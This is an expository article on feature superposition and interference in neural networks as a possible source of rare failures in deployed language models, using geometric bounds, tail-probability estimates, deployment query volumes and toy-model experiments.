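# Feature interference as a possible cause of rare failures in deployed AI models

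## How features share neurons, and why rare failures might follow

Feature interference occurs when a neural network's internal signal for one property of an input picks up part of the signal for another. It arises because networks appear to store more properties than they can keep separate. The disturbance is usually small and harmless. One hypothesis about rare AI failures is that these disturbances could add up on a few unusual inputs, so that the network treats something absent as present and gives a wrong answer. A test set of a million queries might well contain no such input, but a service that answers billions of queries a day would receive one regularly.

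### Features and their directions

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's list by multiplying by weights, adding up the results and usually applying a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed after deployment. Each position in the list is a neuron, so a layer with $m$ neurons represents every input as a point in an $m$-dimensional space, the layer's activation space.

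A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Some neurons respond to a single feature, such as the neurons in certain image models that respond to curves or to dog heads. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper's explanation starts from the idea that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons at once. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", which suggests that gender and royalty each have a direction.

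In this picture, if feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the layer's activations are the sum $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$ The sum is simple, but the strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways. The definition of a feature remains unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing to any. This lack of a definition weakens any claim that two particular features interfered.

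A later layer can read a feature back by taking the inner product of $h$ with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. For directions of length 1, the inner product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, negative if they point apart. The readout for feature $i$ is then

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle .$$

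The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. There would be no interference if all the directions were perpendicular, but a space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer with $m$ dimensions stores more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and this is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, also requires that a single decoding procedure be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, a layer could be said to store any number of features.

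Neurons can also share features without any interference. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie along perpendicular axes, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the readout for one feature picks up nothing from the other. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition, let alone of errors.

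Superposition is workable because of sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored features are active on any one input. A page of French poetry activates features for French and for verse, but not those for tax law, Python code or dog breeds. An inactive feature has strength zero, so it adds nothing to the sum above, however much its direction overlaps with others.

### Three directions in a plane

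A small example with three features and two neurons shows both how sharing can work and how it can fail. Elhage and colleagues observed this arrangement in small networks that they trained, and Shi and colleagues work it out by hand. Put three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

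The inner product of any two of the vectors is $-\tfrac12$. Feature strengths are zero or more, and the decoder passes each readout through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The layer holds $(1, 0)$, and the three readouts are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right values, $1$, $0$ and $0$. The same works for any single feature at any strength, so two neurons can carry three features without loss as long as only one is active at a time.

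With the first two features active at strength 1, the readouts are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the decoder finds the right features but at half their true strength. When all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero and the layer holds $(0, 0)$, the same as when no feature is active. No decoder, however sophisticated, can distinguish these two inputs from the layer's values.

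In this arrangement, interference can only weaken or hide features, because every overlap is negative. With more directions, some overlaps become positive, and an absent feature can appear active. Take five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. One active feature now gives each of its two neighbours a readout of about 0.31. A decoder can remove this interference by subtracting slightly more than 0.31 from every readout before the ReLU, though this also shrinks the true signal. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, while feature 2, which lies between them, is absent. Their sum points along the direction of feature 2, giving it a readout of about 0.62, while features 1 and 3 have readouts of only 0.19. After the subtraction, the decoder outputs only feature 2 and misses the two features that are present. This is a false activation, a feature that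 the network treats as present only because of interference.

### Why training would leave such collisions in place

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error across examples, and a collision that almost never happens hardly affects that average. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which two features share a single number, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, and each is active independently with probability $p$. A ReLU decoder reads both features correctly unless they are active together, when they cancel and it outputs zero for both. This happens with probability $p^2$.

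If each feature occurs on one input in a thousand, the two collide on one in a million. Giving the number to one feature and dropping the other would get one input in a thousand wrong, so training that lowers average error will push strongly toward sharing. The shared code scores about 99.9% on the usual measure, the share of each feature's variance that the decoder recovers, but it fails on every input where both features are present. The main reason to take the hypothesis seriously is that a code can score well on average and still always fail on a particular combination of features.

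The example assumes that the two features are independent, but properties of real text are not. French words and French place names, for instance, often appear together. When two features often occur together, interference between them frequently increases the training loss, so training should push their directions apart. One would therefore expect the worst remaining overlaps to be between features that rarely occurred together in the training data, and failures to appear when users' inputs combine them.

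### From a collision to a harmful answer

A collision inside a layer is still a long way from an incident. For interference to cause a rare failure in a deployed model, each of the following has to happen:

1. A query contains an unusual combination of features whose directions overlap badly.
2. The overlap is large enough to cause a false activation (or to hide a real feature, which could do the same damage).
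3. Later layers do not correct it.
4. The disturbance changes the output, and does not just nudge numbers that had no bearing on the answer.
5. The changed output is harmful. Many would be odd or slightly worse, and nobody would notice.

The probability of a harmful interference error on one query is the product of the five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having happened. This product must also be high enough to produce failures at deployment volume and low enough that testing seldom finds one.

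Some invented numbers show how hard that last condition is to meet. If the combination occurs in one query in 100,000 and each of the other four steps has a one in ten chance, one query in a billion produces a harmful error. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that makes two or three harmful errors daily, while a test set of a million ordinary queries has about one chance in a thousand of containing one. If the four later steps each have a one in three chance instead, the service produces about 300 errors a day and the test set has roughly one chance in nine of catching one, so a developer who tests repeatedly will soon find the problem. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the service produces one such error every eleven years. In principle, a wide range of error rates would produce failures in deployment that testing misses, but moderate changes in these unknown probabilities move a model out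 of that range in either direction.

The least certain of these quantities is probably the chance that later layers fail to correct the disturbance. Elhage and colleagues note that nonlinear functions can filter out small amounts of noise. The subtraction in the five-direction example does this, and it works even on collisions the model never met in training because it removes anything small. But the false activation in that example was larger than the true signals, so a filter based on size would keep the false activation and remove the true signals. Later layers are also unlikely to learn a correction for a specific combination that hardly ever occurred in training. The chance that correction fails therefore depends largely on whether large disturbances are mostly sums of many small ones, which early filtering could reduce, or come from a few badly placed directions.

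A network with a million features has about 500 billion pairs of features, and far more triples. Even if each harmful pair is extremely rare, there may be enough of them that the chance of a query activating at least one is not negligible. The failures would then look unrelated, each with its own odd trigger, and fixing one would do little to prevent the others.

### How many queries a large service receives

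OpenAI's ChatGPT shows how heavily a deployed model can be used. According to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, by mid-2025 it had over 700 million weekly users, and people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second.

Use has grown since. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would be about 4.3 billion a day. The rate per user may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, but a fast-growing service also has many new users, who would lower the average.

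Fry also put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* gives a 2025 figure of about 14 billion Google searches a day. A fifth of that would be 2.8 billion, and searches are only part of what people use ChatGPT for. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so this is weak support. Still, 2.5 billion messages a day looks like a safe lower figure for late 2026, which is more than 900 billion a year. A language model also repeats its whole calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so interference has several hundred chances to occur in a single reply.

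### Errors that look like interference

An interference error is a wrong output caused by interference, though other causes can produce the same output. For example, if a vet asks a model in Portuguese for the dose of a painkiller for a parrot and the model gives the dose for a child, the cause might be interference or something else.

If interference caused the mistake, the features for Portuguese, birds and dosing, all active at once, happened to add up to something close to the direction for children's medicine. None of them would do this alone, and the link would have no basis in the training data. The mistake could instead come from a learned association. Perhaps most of the training text about dosing by body weight concerned children, and the network learned to link the two. It would then be accurately representing a misleading pattern in its data, and would probably make the same mistake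 about a hamster, or in English. To make the distinction exact, Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a trained network as a noisy simulation of a much larger one that has the same features and no interference. The larger network would make the mistake only if it came from a learned association. Nobody can build that larger network for a real model, so investigators have to rely on indirect evidence.

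The wrong dose could also result from random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the wrong dose has a probability of one in a million, it will appear about once in a million runs of the same query, with nothing unusual happening inside the network. Alternatively, a software bug or defective chip may change the numbers, so that the machine carries out a different calculation from the one the weights specify. Companies have reported such faults in published postmortems of incidents.

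Unlike an unlucky draw or a fault, interference is completely determined by the input and the weights, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If interference errors are rare, it is therefore because the inputs that trigger them are rare. Running one test query a million times will reveal an unlikely draw, but it tests for interference on only one input.

The causes can also combine. Interference may only shift the probabilities, raising the chance of the wrong dose on this one query from one in a billion to one in fifty. The vet who tries again will then most likely get a correct answer and attribute the wrong one to chance, although interference made the error far more likely.

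Even an error that the input fully determines can be hard to reproduce. The input includes the user's last question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents, the operator's hidden instructions and the part of the reply that the model has already written. A user who retypes the question in a new conversation sends a different input, which may not activate the combination of features that caused the error.

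## How often interference should become large: calculations

Interference can cause a failure only if the overlaps among the features active on a query add up to a false activation. A simple geometric calculation uses the layer's width, the number of features it stores and the number active at once to estimate roughly how often this happens. Small changes in these quantities can change the estimate by a factor of millions.

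### The smallest possible overlap

Suppose a layer with $m$ dimensions stores $n$ features as vectors of length 1, and $n$ is larger than $m$. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, gives a minimum for how much the vectors overlap.

To derive it, write the inner products of all the directions into a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to $n$. The table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space when used as a matrix, also add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them differ from zero, because the directions lie in an $m$-dimensional space. If at most $m$ numbers add up to $n$, their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$, with the minimum when all $m$ are equal. The squared eigenvalues have the same total as the squared entries of the table, so subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves

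$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{m} - n = \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The sum has $n(n-1)$ terms. Dividing by that number gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap, $\mu$, must be at least the square root of the average:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} .$$

For three directions in a plane, the bound is exactly ½, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt m$ however many features the layer stores. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, it is about 0.01.

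### The worst combination of features

A single overlap of 0.01 is harmless, but many can add up. If at most $k$ features are active, each with a strength between −1 and 1, the interference on any readout is at most $k\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute overlap between two features. A layer that keeps $k\mu$ below the tolerable error is therefore safe for every combination of up to $k$ active features, including those that never occurred in training.

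Such a guarantee requires many dimensions. Suppose that later layers treat a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, and that 100 features are active. Every overlap must then stay below 0.005, and the Welch bound implies that a million features need at least 38,000 dimensions. Known constructions need far more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that randomly chosen directions keep all overlaps below $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the width is $\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln n + \ln\frac1\delta\right)$. For a 99% chance of success in this example, the formula gives 2.6 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature.

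Garg and colleagues prove that if a single inner product has to read each feature accurately on every input, the required width grows almost with the square of $k$, even if the network stores a feature along one direction and reads it along another. If the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable error. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that some feature has this much interference with at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these shift its readout in the same direction, so an input on which exactly those $k$ are active produces an error above $\varepsilon$. Adding a threshold or an activation function to the readout hardly changes the result.

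The theorem leaves out constants, and its conditions don't cover 100 active features among a million. But a direct calculation for random directions gives the same conclusion. Among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the twelve that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps averaging about 0.044. If those twelve features are active and the given one is absent, its readout is about 0.53. Every feature in the layer has twelve such neighbors, so inputs that make a simple readout fail almost certainly exist, though they may be so unusual that no user ever sends one.

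### The typical combination

On most inputs, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so if the direction is random, each squared coordinate averages $1/m$. It follows that the overlap between two random directions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. If $k$ features are active at strength 1, the interference on an absent feature is a sum of $k$ such overlaps. The variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the sum is

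$$\sigma = \sqrt{k/m}.$$

With $m = 10{,}000$, a plausible width for a large language model, $k = 100$ and a million stored features, the readout of each absent feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. If the readout follows a normal distribution, its chance of exceeding a threshold $\theta$ is the area under the normal curve beyond $\theta/\sigma$ standard deviations. Multiplying that chance by a million gives the expected number of false activations. A language model computes separate activations for every token, so the figures below are expected numbers per token position in a single layer.

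| Threshold | False activations, 100 active | False activations, 200 active | Real features missed, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 200 | 0.00003 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 11 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 6 in ten billion | 0.008 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces false activations by a factor of almost 500 million. Doubling the number of active features undoes most of this reduction. The standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.14, which puts the 0.8 threshold 5.7 standard deviations away instead of 8. The rate then rises by a factor of about 10 million, to one false activation in every 130 positions.

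The last column shows that a high threshold makes the network miss real features. The network misses a real feature of strength 1 if interference pushes its readout below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, interference of −0.2, or two standard deviations, is enough to do this, so the network would miss about two of its 100 real features at every position. With a threshold of 0.5, it would almost never miss one but would have a false activation at every third or fourth position. A model that works well probably has less noise than this, stronger signals, or a better way of reading features than a single threshold.

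Suppose a large service produces 2.5 billion replies a day of 400 tokens each, or a trillion token positions. A rate of 6 in ten billion would mean about 600 false activations a day in one layer, while a test set of a million replies would have roughly a one in five chance of containing any. This is close to the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, but few settings produce it. At a threshold of 0.8, $k$ must be between about 84 and 97 for the service to have at least one false activation a day and the test set to have less than a one in ten chance of containing one. With fewer active features, false activations almost never happen, and with more, testing has a good chance of finding them.

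Real inputs vary in how many features they activate, and those that activate the most would account for most of the false activations. If one position in 10,000 had 200 active features and the rest had 100, those rare positions would produce over 99.9% of the false activations at the 0.8 threshold. Interference errors should therefore be concentrated on inputs that combine unusually many things, which investigators could check.

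The table uses the normal curve, but a proven bound gives a similar picture. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for random directions and any fixed set of $k$ active features, the probability that at least one readout is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$2n\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2k}\right).$$

In the example, this comes to 3% for an error of 0.6 and one in 40 million for an error of 0.8. These figures are 30 to 40 times higher than those in the table, as expected of an upper limit, but they depend on $k/m$ just as steeply. The formula also shows that protecting typical inputs requires a much smaller width than protecting all of them. For a tolerance of 0.5, a width of 23,000 reduces the failure probability to one in a million and 34,000 reduces it to one in a trillion, compared with the 2.6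 million needed for the guarantee for every input.

Vompa also compared the normal approximation with simulations that used random directions, 2 to 24 active features and up to 512 dimensions. The approximation came closer to the observed failure rate as failures became rarer. The comparison used 40,000 trials per setting and required at least 100 failures, so it could not test failure rates below one in 400. The lowest rate in the table is about four million times smaller than that.

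### Where the estimate is likely to fail

The normal curve should be accurate even at eight standard deviations when directions are random. The same can't be assumed for trained networks, because training arranges their directions and the features active on a real input are related.

Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. If an active feature has an overlap of 0.3 with a related feature that is absent, the other features need to supply only 0.5 to reach a threshold of 0.8. That is five standard deviations instead of eight, which makes it about 460 million times more likely. The resulting mistake may be trivial, such as treating a text about December as one about Christmas. But the model could also confuse two blood thinners, and that mistake would be hard to distinguish from a learned association.

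Small positive correlations among the active features also make large interference more frequent. If the directions of 100 active features overlap by 0.01 on average, the variance of their interference on an unrelated feature nearly doubles. The features contribute 100 units of variance separately, and the 9,900 ordered pairs add 0.01 each, or 99 in total. Random overlaps are typically this large too, but about half are negative, so they cancel. A small positive average overlap among the features of one topic therefore has the same effect as doubling $k$, which made interference above the 0.8 threshold ten million times more frequent.

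Uneven strengths have a similar effect, since one feature of strength 10 contributes as much variance as 100 features of strength 1. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-4B. These tools estimate a network's features by rewriting its activations as sums of a few learned directions. The strengths found this way were very uneven, with a few extreme values.

Other departures from the random picture would make errors rarer. Training may push apart the directions of features that would otherwise interfere often. Later layers may also do more than compare one readout with a threshold. Classical results on sparse signals show that a decoder that searches for the few active features jointly can recover all of them exactly from a width roughly proportional to $k\ln(n/k)$. In the example, this expression is about 900, before constant factors. Vompa cites a proof that transformers,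 the type of network behind most language models, can do this kind of decoding. A network that did so could identify the active features correctly in many cases where interference would cause a simple readout to fail.

The numbers that go into the estimate are mostly unknown as well. As a partial check, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps in the output matrices of four families of open language models, treating every token in the vocabulary as a feature. They found an average squared overlap of roughly $1/m$, as for random directions. This supports the typical size of an overlap in one part of the network, but does not show how large the largest overlaps are. It is also unclear which overlaps to measure elsewhere in the network. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all features lie along nearly the same direction, yet simple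 readouts still work because every readout direction is almost perpendicular to the part that the features share.

The number of features is uncertain by orders of magnitude. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified about twelve million in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the study's researchers thought it likely that many more remained. The number active at once matters more, and researchers often choose it themselves. Vompa, for example, fixed it at 32 for Qwen3-4B. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.5, 32 active features would give one false activation in two trillion positions, while 200 active features would give 200 false activations at every position. With that much uncertainty, the estimate can show that tail failures from interference are possible, but not whether a particular model has them.

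### How strongly training penalises a rare collision

Whatever the initial arrangement, training puts less pressure on a model to remove harmful overlaps that rarely cause errors. The pressure to fix an error is proportional to its severity multiplied by its frequency, so a collision that happens once in a billion tokens has a millionth of the influence on the weights of an equally severe one that happens once in a thousand. Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, argue on these grounds that training gives little signal against interference between features that it does not present together.

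The number of possible feature combinations supports this argument less strongly than it seems to. A million features form about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ triples, far more than the $10^{14}$ tokens in a training set of 100 trillion tokens. But if 100 features are active at each position, each position contains about 160,000 triples. The training set would then contain about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ occurrences of triples, or about 100 for each distinct triple on average.

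These occurrences would be spread very unevenly. Three independent features, each active on one position in 10,000, would coincide about 100 times. If each is active on one position in a million, the chance that they ever coincide in training is one in 10,000. Larger combinations would be rare even on average, with each distinct set of four features occurring about 0.01 times in the training data. In the random-direction picture, a false activation usually requires dozens of features that each push slightly in the same direction, and most sets of that size would never occur in training.

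The main reply is that training can affect combinations absent from the training data. The interference from any combination is a sum of pairwise overlaps, and a million features have only $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. On average, each pair would occur about a million times in the same training set. If training shrinks an overlap because of common inputs, that overlap is also smaller in every unseen combination that includes the pair. Thresholds that remove small interference also generalise to unseen combinations, as in the five-direction example.

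However, a threshold that filters out small interference also removes much of the pressure to reduce it during training. With a purely linear readout, an overlap between two features adds to the error whenever one of them is active, so training constantly pushes the overlap down. With a threshold, a small overlap adds no error until other overlaps bring the total interference above the threshold.

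How well this generalisation works may depend on how common the features are. In the small networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the more frequent features had overlaps close to the minimum that the Welch bound allows, while the less frequent ones had larger overlaps on average. If language models are similar, combinations of common features would be fairly safe even when the combination is new. Combinations of rare features would be the riskiest, because those features would overlap more and training would include the fewest examples of them together.

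### Computing new features from overlapping ones

The calculations so far treat a layer as a store of features. But a network also computes new features from old ones, and interference left over from one layer becomes an error in the next layer's input. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that these errors need not build up, at least when each feature is either fully present or absent and only a few are present at once.

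Their design alternates computing layers with error-correction layers. A correction layer gives each feature a new direction, made up of a random set of neurons with a random plus or minus sign for each. It reads every feature from the incoming activations and adds the result, with the appropriate sign, to that feature's neurons. Each neuron then holds a whole number plus some noise from interference. If the noise is below 1/3, a staircase-shaped function built from ReLUs rounds the value to the nearest whole number. This removes the incoming noise, so the only remaining interference comes from overlaps between the new directions.

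The rounding removes small errors but enlarges large ones. If an absent feature has a readout of 0.2, it puts 0.2 on its neurons, which the staircase rounds to 0. If the readout is 0.8, the staircase rounds it to 1, and the feature leaves the layer at full strength, as if it had been present. Rounding should greatly reduce the number of interference errors, but those that remain would be indistinguishable from present features in later layers. Errors can also arise when three or more active features share a neuron, since their total may fall outside the staircase's range of −2 to 2.

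For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues guarantee correct results on all but a "negligible" fraction of inputs, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any power of the network's size as the network grows. The guarantee gives no number for a network of a given size, and a failure rate of one in a billion could be negligible in this sense and still matter to a large service. The hidden factors can also be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that one of Hänni and colleagues' width bounds contains the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Perturbation experiments can test whether trained language models correct errors at all.

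They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the combination "A and B" readable for every pair of features, even though the network hasn't been trained to use it. A false activation does no harm if no later layer uses the feature, so the $n$ in the estimate should include only features that later layers use.

Adler and Shavit set a limit on the number of features a network can compute. A network that can be set up to produce any ordering of $n$ outputs needs about $n \log n$ bits in its weights to specify the ordering. A layer that connects $m$ neurons to $m$ others has $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, such a network can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features, or roughly ten million for a width of 10,000, ignoring constants. (A network built for one specific task could need fewer weights.) Storage alone has no comparable limit, since the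 number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width. The limit makes little difference to the false activation rate, because ten times as many features means only ten times as many false activations, whereas doubling the number active at once meant ten million times as many.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute with overlapping features and make no errors, using close to the minimum number of neurons. Networks can therefore use superposition without interference errors. However, the construction is efficient only when very few features are active, because allowing $v$ active features multiplies the network's size by a factor that includes $2^v$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 features. The construction also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

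### Why a lower average error can leave rare failures

Wider models should have less interference, and their average loss fits this expectation. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, over a wide range of feature frequencies, provided that the network stored nearly all its features in superposition. The loss also rose roughly in proportion to the number of active features, $k$. Both results match the random-direction estimate of $k/m$. In language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted $1/m$. Shi and colleagues caution that this agreement does not establish that interference is the cause of the loss throughout a network.

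If the normal curve held, more width would soon eliminate the rare failures as well. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.8, going from 10,000 to 20,000 dimensions would halve the mean squared interference and cut the false activation rate from 6 in $10^{10}$ to about 6 in $10^{24}$. But a wider model may also detect more features in each input. If the number of active features doubles along with the width, the standard deviation stays at 0.1 and the tail does not shrink.

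A few badly placed directions could also produce many false activations while barely affecting the average. Suppose a model has ordinary noise with a mean square of 0.01, and one readout in a million also receives interference of 1. This raises the mean square by one part in 10,000, too little to notice in a loss curve. But with a million features, it produces an average of one false activation per token position, instead of 6 per ten billion positions.

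A loss function that gives more weight to large errors can change how a network distributes its errors. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to process 100 features. When they trained it on squared error, it handled only half of the features. When they used higher powers of the error, it spread its errors almost evenly. Developers usually pretrain language models on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. A confident mistake greatly increases the loss on that token, but a rare one barely changes the average. A loss of 20 on one token in a billion, which means giving the correct token a probability of about one in 500 million, adds just 0.00000002 to the average.

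## Toy-model experiments

The random-direction estimate ignores the effect of training, which may place feature directions much better or much worse than chance would. Researchers can observe this effect in toy models, very small networks trained on artificial data. Because they generate the features themselves, they know which ones each input contains and can tell exactly when a readout fails.

### What the network stores as features become sparser

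In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A layer with only $m$ neurons compresses the list into $h = Wx$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions. A readout then tries to restore the original list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

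This is the inner-product readout from the introduction with a bias $b_i$ added for each feature. A negative bias has the same effect as the subtraction in the five-direction example. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five neurons and 20 features of decreasing importance, the number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity. If every feature is active on every input, the network represents the five most important features in one dimension each and leaves out the other fifteen. As the features become sparser, it starts to store extra ones in overlapping directions, and the most important features are the last to share dimensions. A network without the ReLU stores five features at every level of sparsity.

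Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons. The features formed small groups, and each group occupied a few dimensions perpendicular to those of the other groups.

| Group | Dimensions used | Features per dimension | Overlaps within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | −1 |
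| Pentagon | 2 | 2.5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a twisted cube) | 3 | 2.67 | some positive, some negative |

Positive overlaps appear only in the groups with more than two features per dimension. In general, at most $2m$ directions can fit into $m$ dimensions without positive overlap. Up to this limit, a network can arrange its features so that the readout misses or weakens some of them but never produces a false activation. A language model with a million features in 10,000 dimensions would be far above the limit.

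The grouping also changes where interference comes from. When features point in random directions, a false activation usually requires dozens of them to each add a little interference in the same direction. In a pentagon, only the four other features can interfere with a given feature, and two of them are enough to cause a false activation. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model, so they are weak evidence about language models.

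### Two features in opposite directions

In the opposite pair, described in the introduction, two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes its interference with the other, so the readout can fail only when both are active on the same input (co-activation). If $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.3$, then $h = 0.5$, and the readout gives 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second. If the two strengths are equal, it gives 0 for both.

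If the two features are independent and each is active with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$, both are active with probability $p^2$, or on one input in 100 million. If each message to a service counts as one input, a service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day will have about 25 failures daily, while a test set of a million messages has a 1% chance of containing one.

Sharing still gives a lower average error than dropping one of the features, even when one matters far more than the other. Suppose the features have importances $I_1$ and $I_2$, and each is simply present or absent. Sharing adds $(I_1 + I_2)p^2$ to the average error and dropping the second feature adds $I_2\,p$, so sharing gives the lower error when $I_2/I_1$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, which is about one in 10,000 here. Training would therefore produce a model in which a trivial feature occasionally erases one thousands of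 times more important. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can remain optimal even with unlimited training data, so more data of the same kind would not necessarily remove the problem.

A full layer of such pairs would fail much more often than any single pair. With 10,000 dimensions and 20,000 features, about two features would be active at a time, and some pair would collide on one input in 10,000. A test set of a million inputs would contain about 100 collisions, nearly all from different pairs. If the developer repaired every pair that collided, about 99% of the pairs would remain undetected, and the failure rate would fall by only about 1%.

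### When overlap helps

The figure of $p^2$ assumes that features occur independently. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together and others never occur together. The network tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together when it had room. With less room, it gave them similar directions, and with even less, it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, pointing in opposite directions where possible. Collisions should therefore be rarer than $p^2$ on inputs like those in training.

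Real text has much richer correlations than these artificial inputs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy model but replaced its inputs with lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The model gave related words overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped. For instance, "December" contributed to the readout for "Christmas" when both were in the passage. Interference from all twelve months together nearly cancelled out, so a passage that named every month didn't produce a false "Christmas".

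The network relied heavily on related words to reconstruct "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, because the band members' names and other related words added to its readout. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal from the related words.

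This suggests another kind of failure, in which the network misses a feature because the features that usually occur with it are absent. For example, if a plumber's invoice mentions the Beatles once, the network might barely represent the word. This failure requires only one feature in an unusual context, so its rate is $p$ multiplied by the share of contexts that are unusual. If $p$ is one in 10,000 and one context in a hundred is unusual, the failure occurs on one input in a million, which is 100 times as often as two independent features collide.

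The random-direction estimate may therefore overstate the harm on familiar inputs, where much of the interference strengthens features that are present. It may understate the harm on unfamiliar inputs, because the overlaps follow correlations in the training data that no longer hold, and the resulting interference may not cancel out. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference matches the signal less well when a new input departs from those correlations.

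These results also make it harder to distinguish an interference error from a learned association. If "December" wrongly activates "Christmas", the immediate cause is an overlap between directions, but training created the overlap because the two words occur together.

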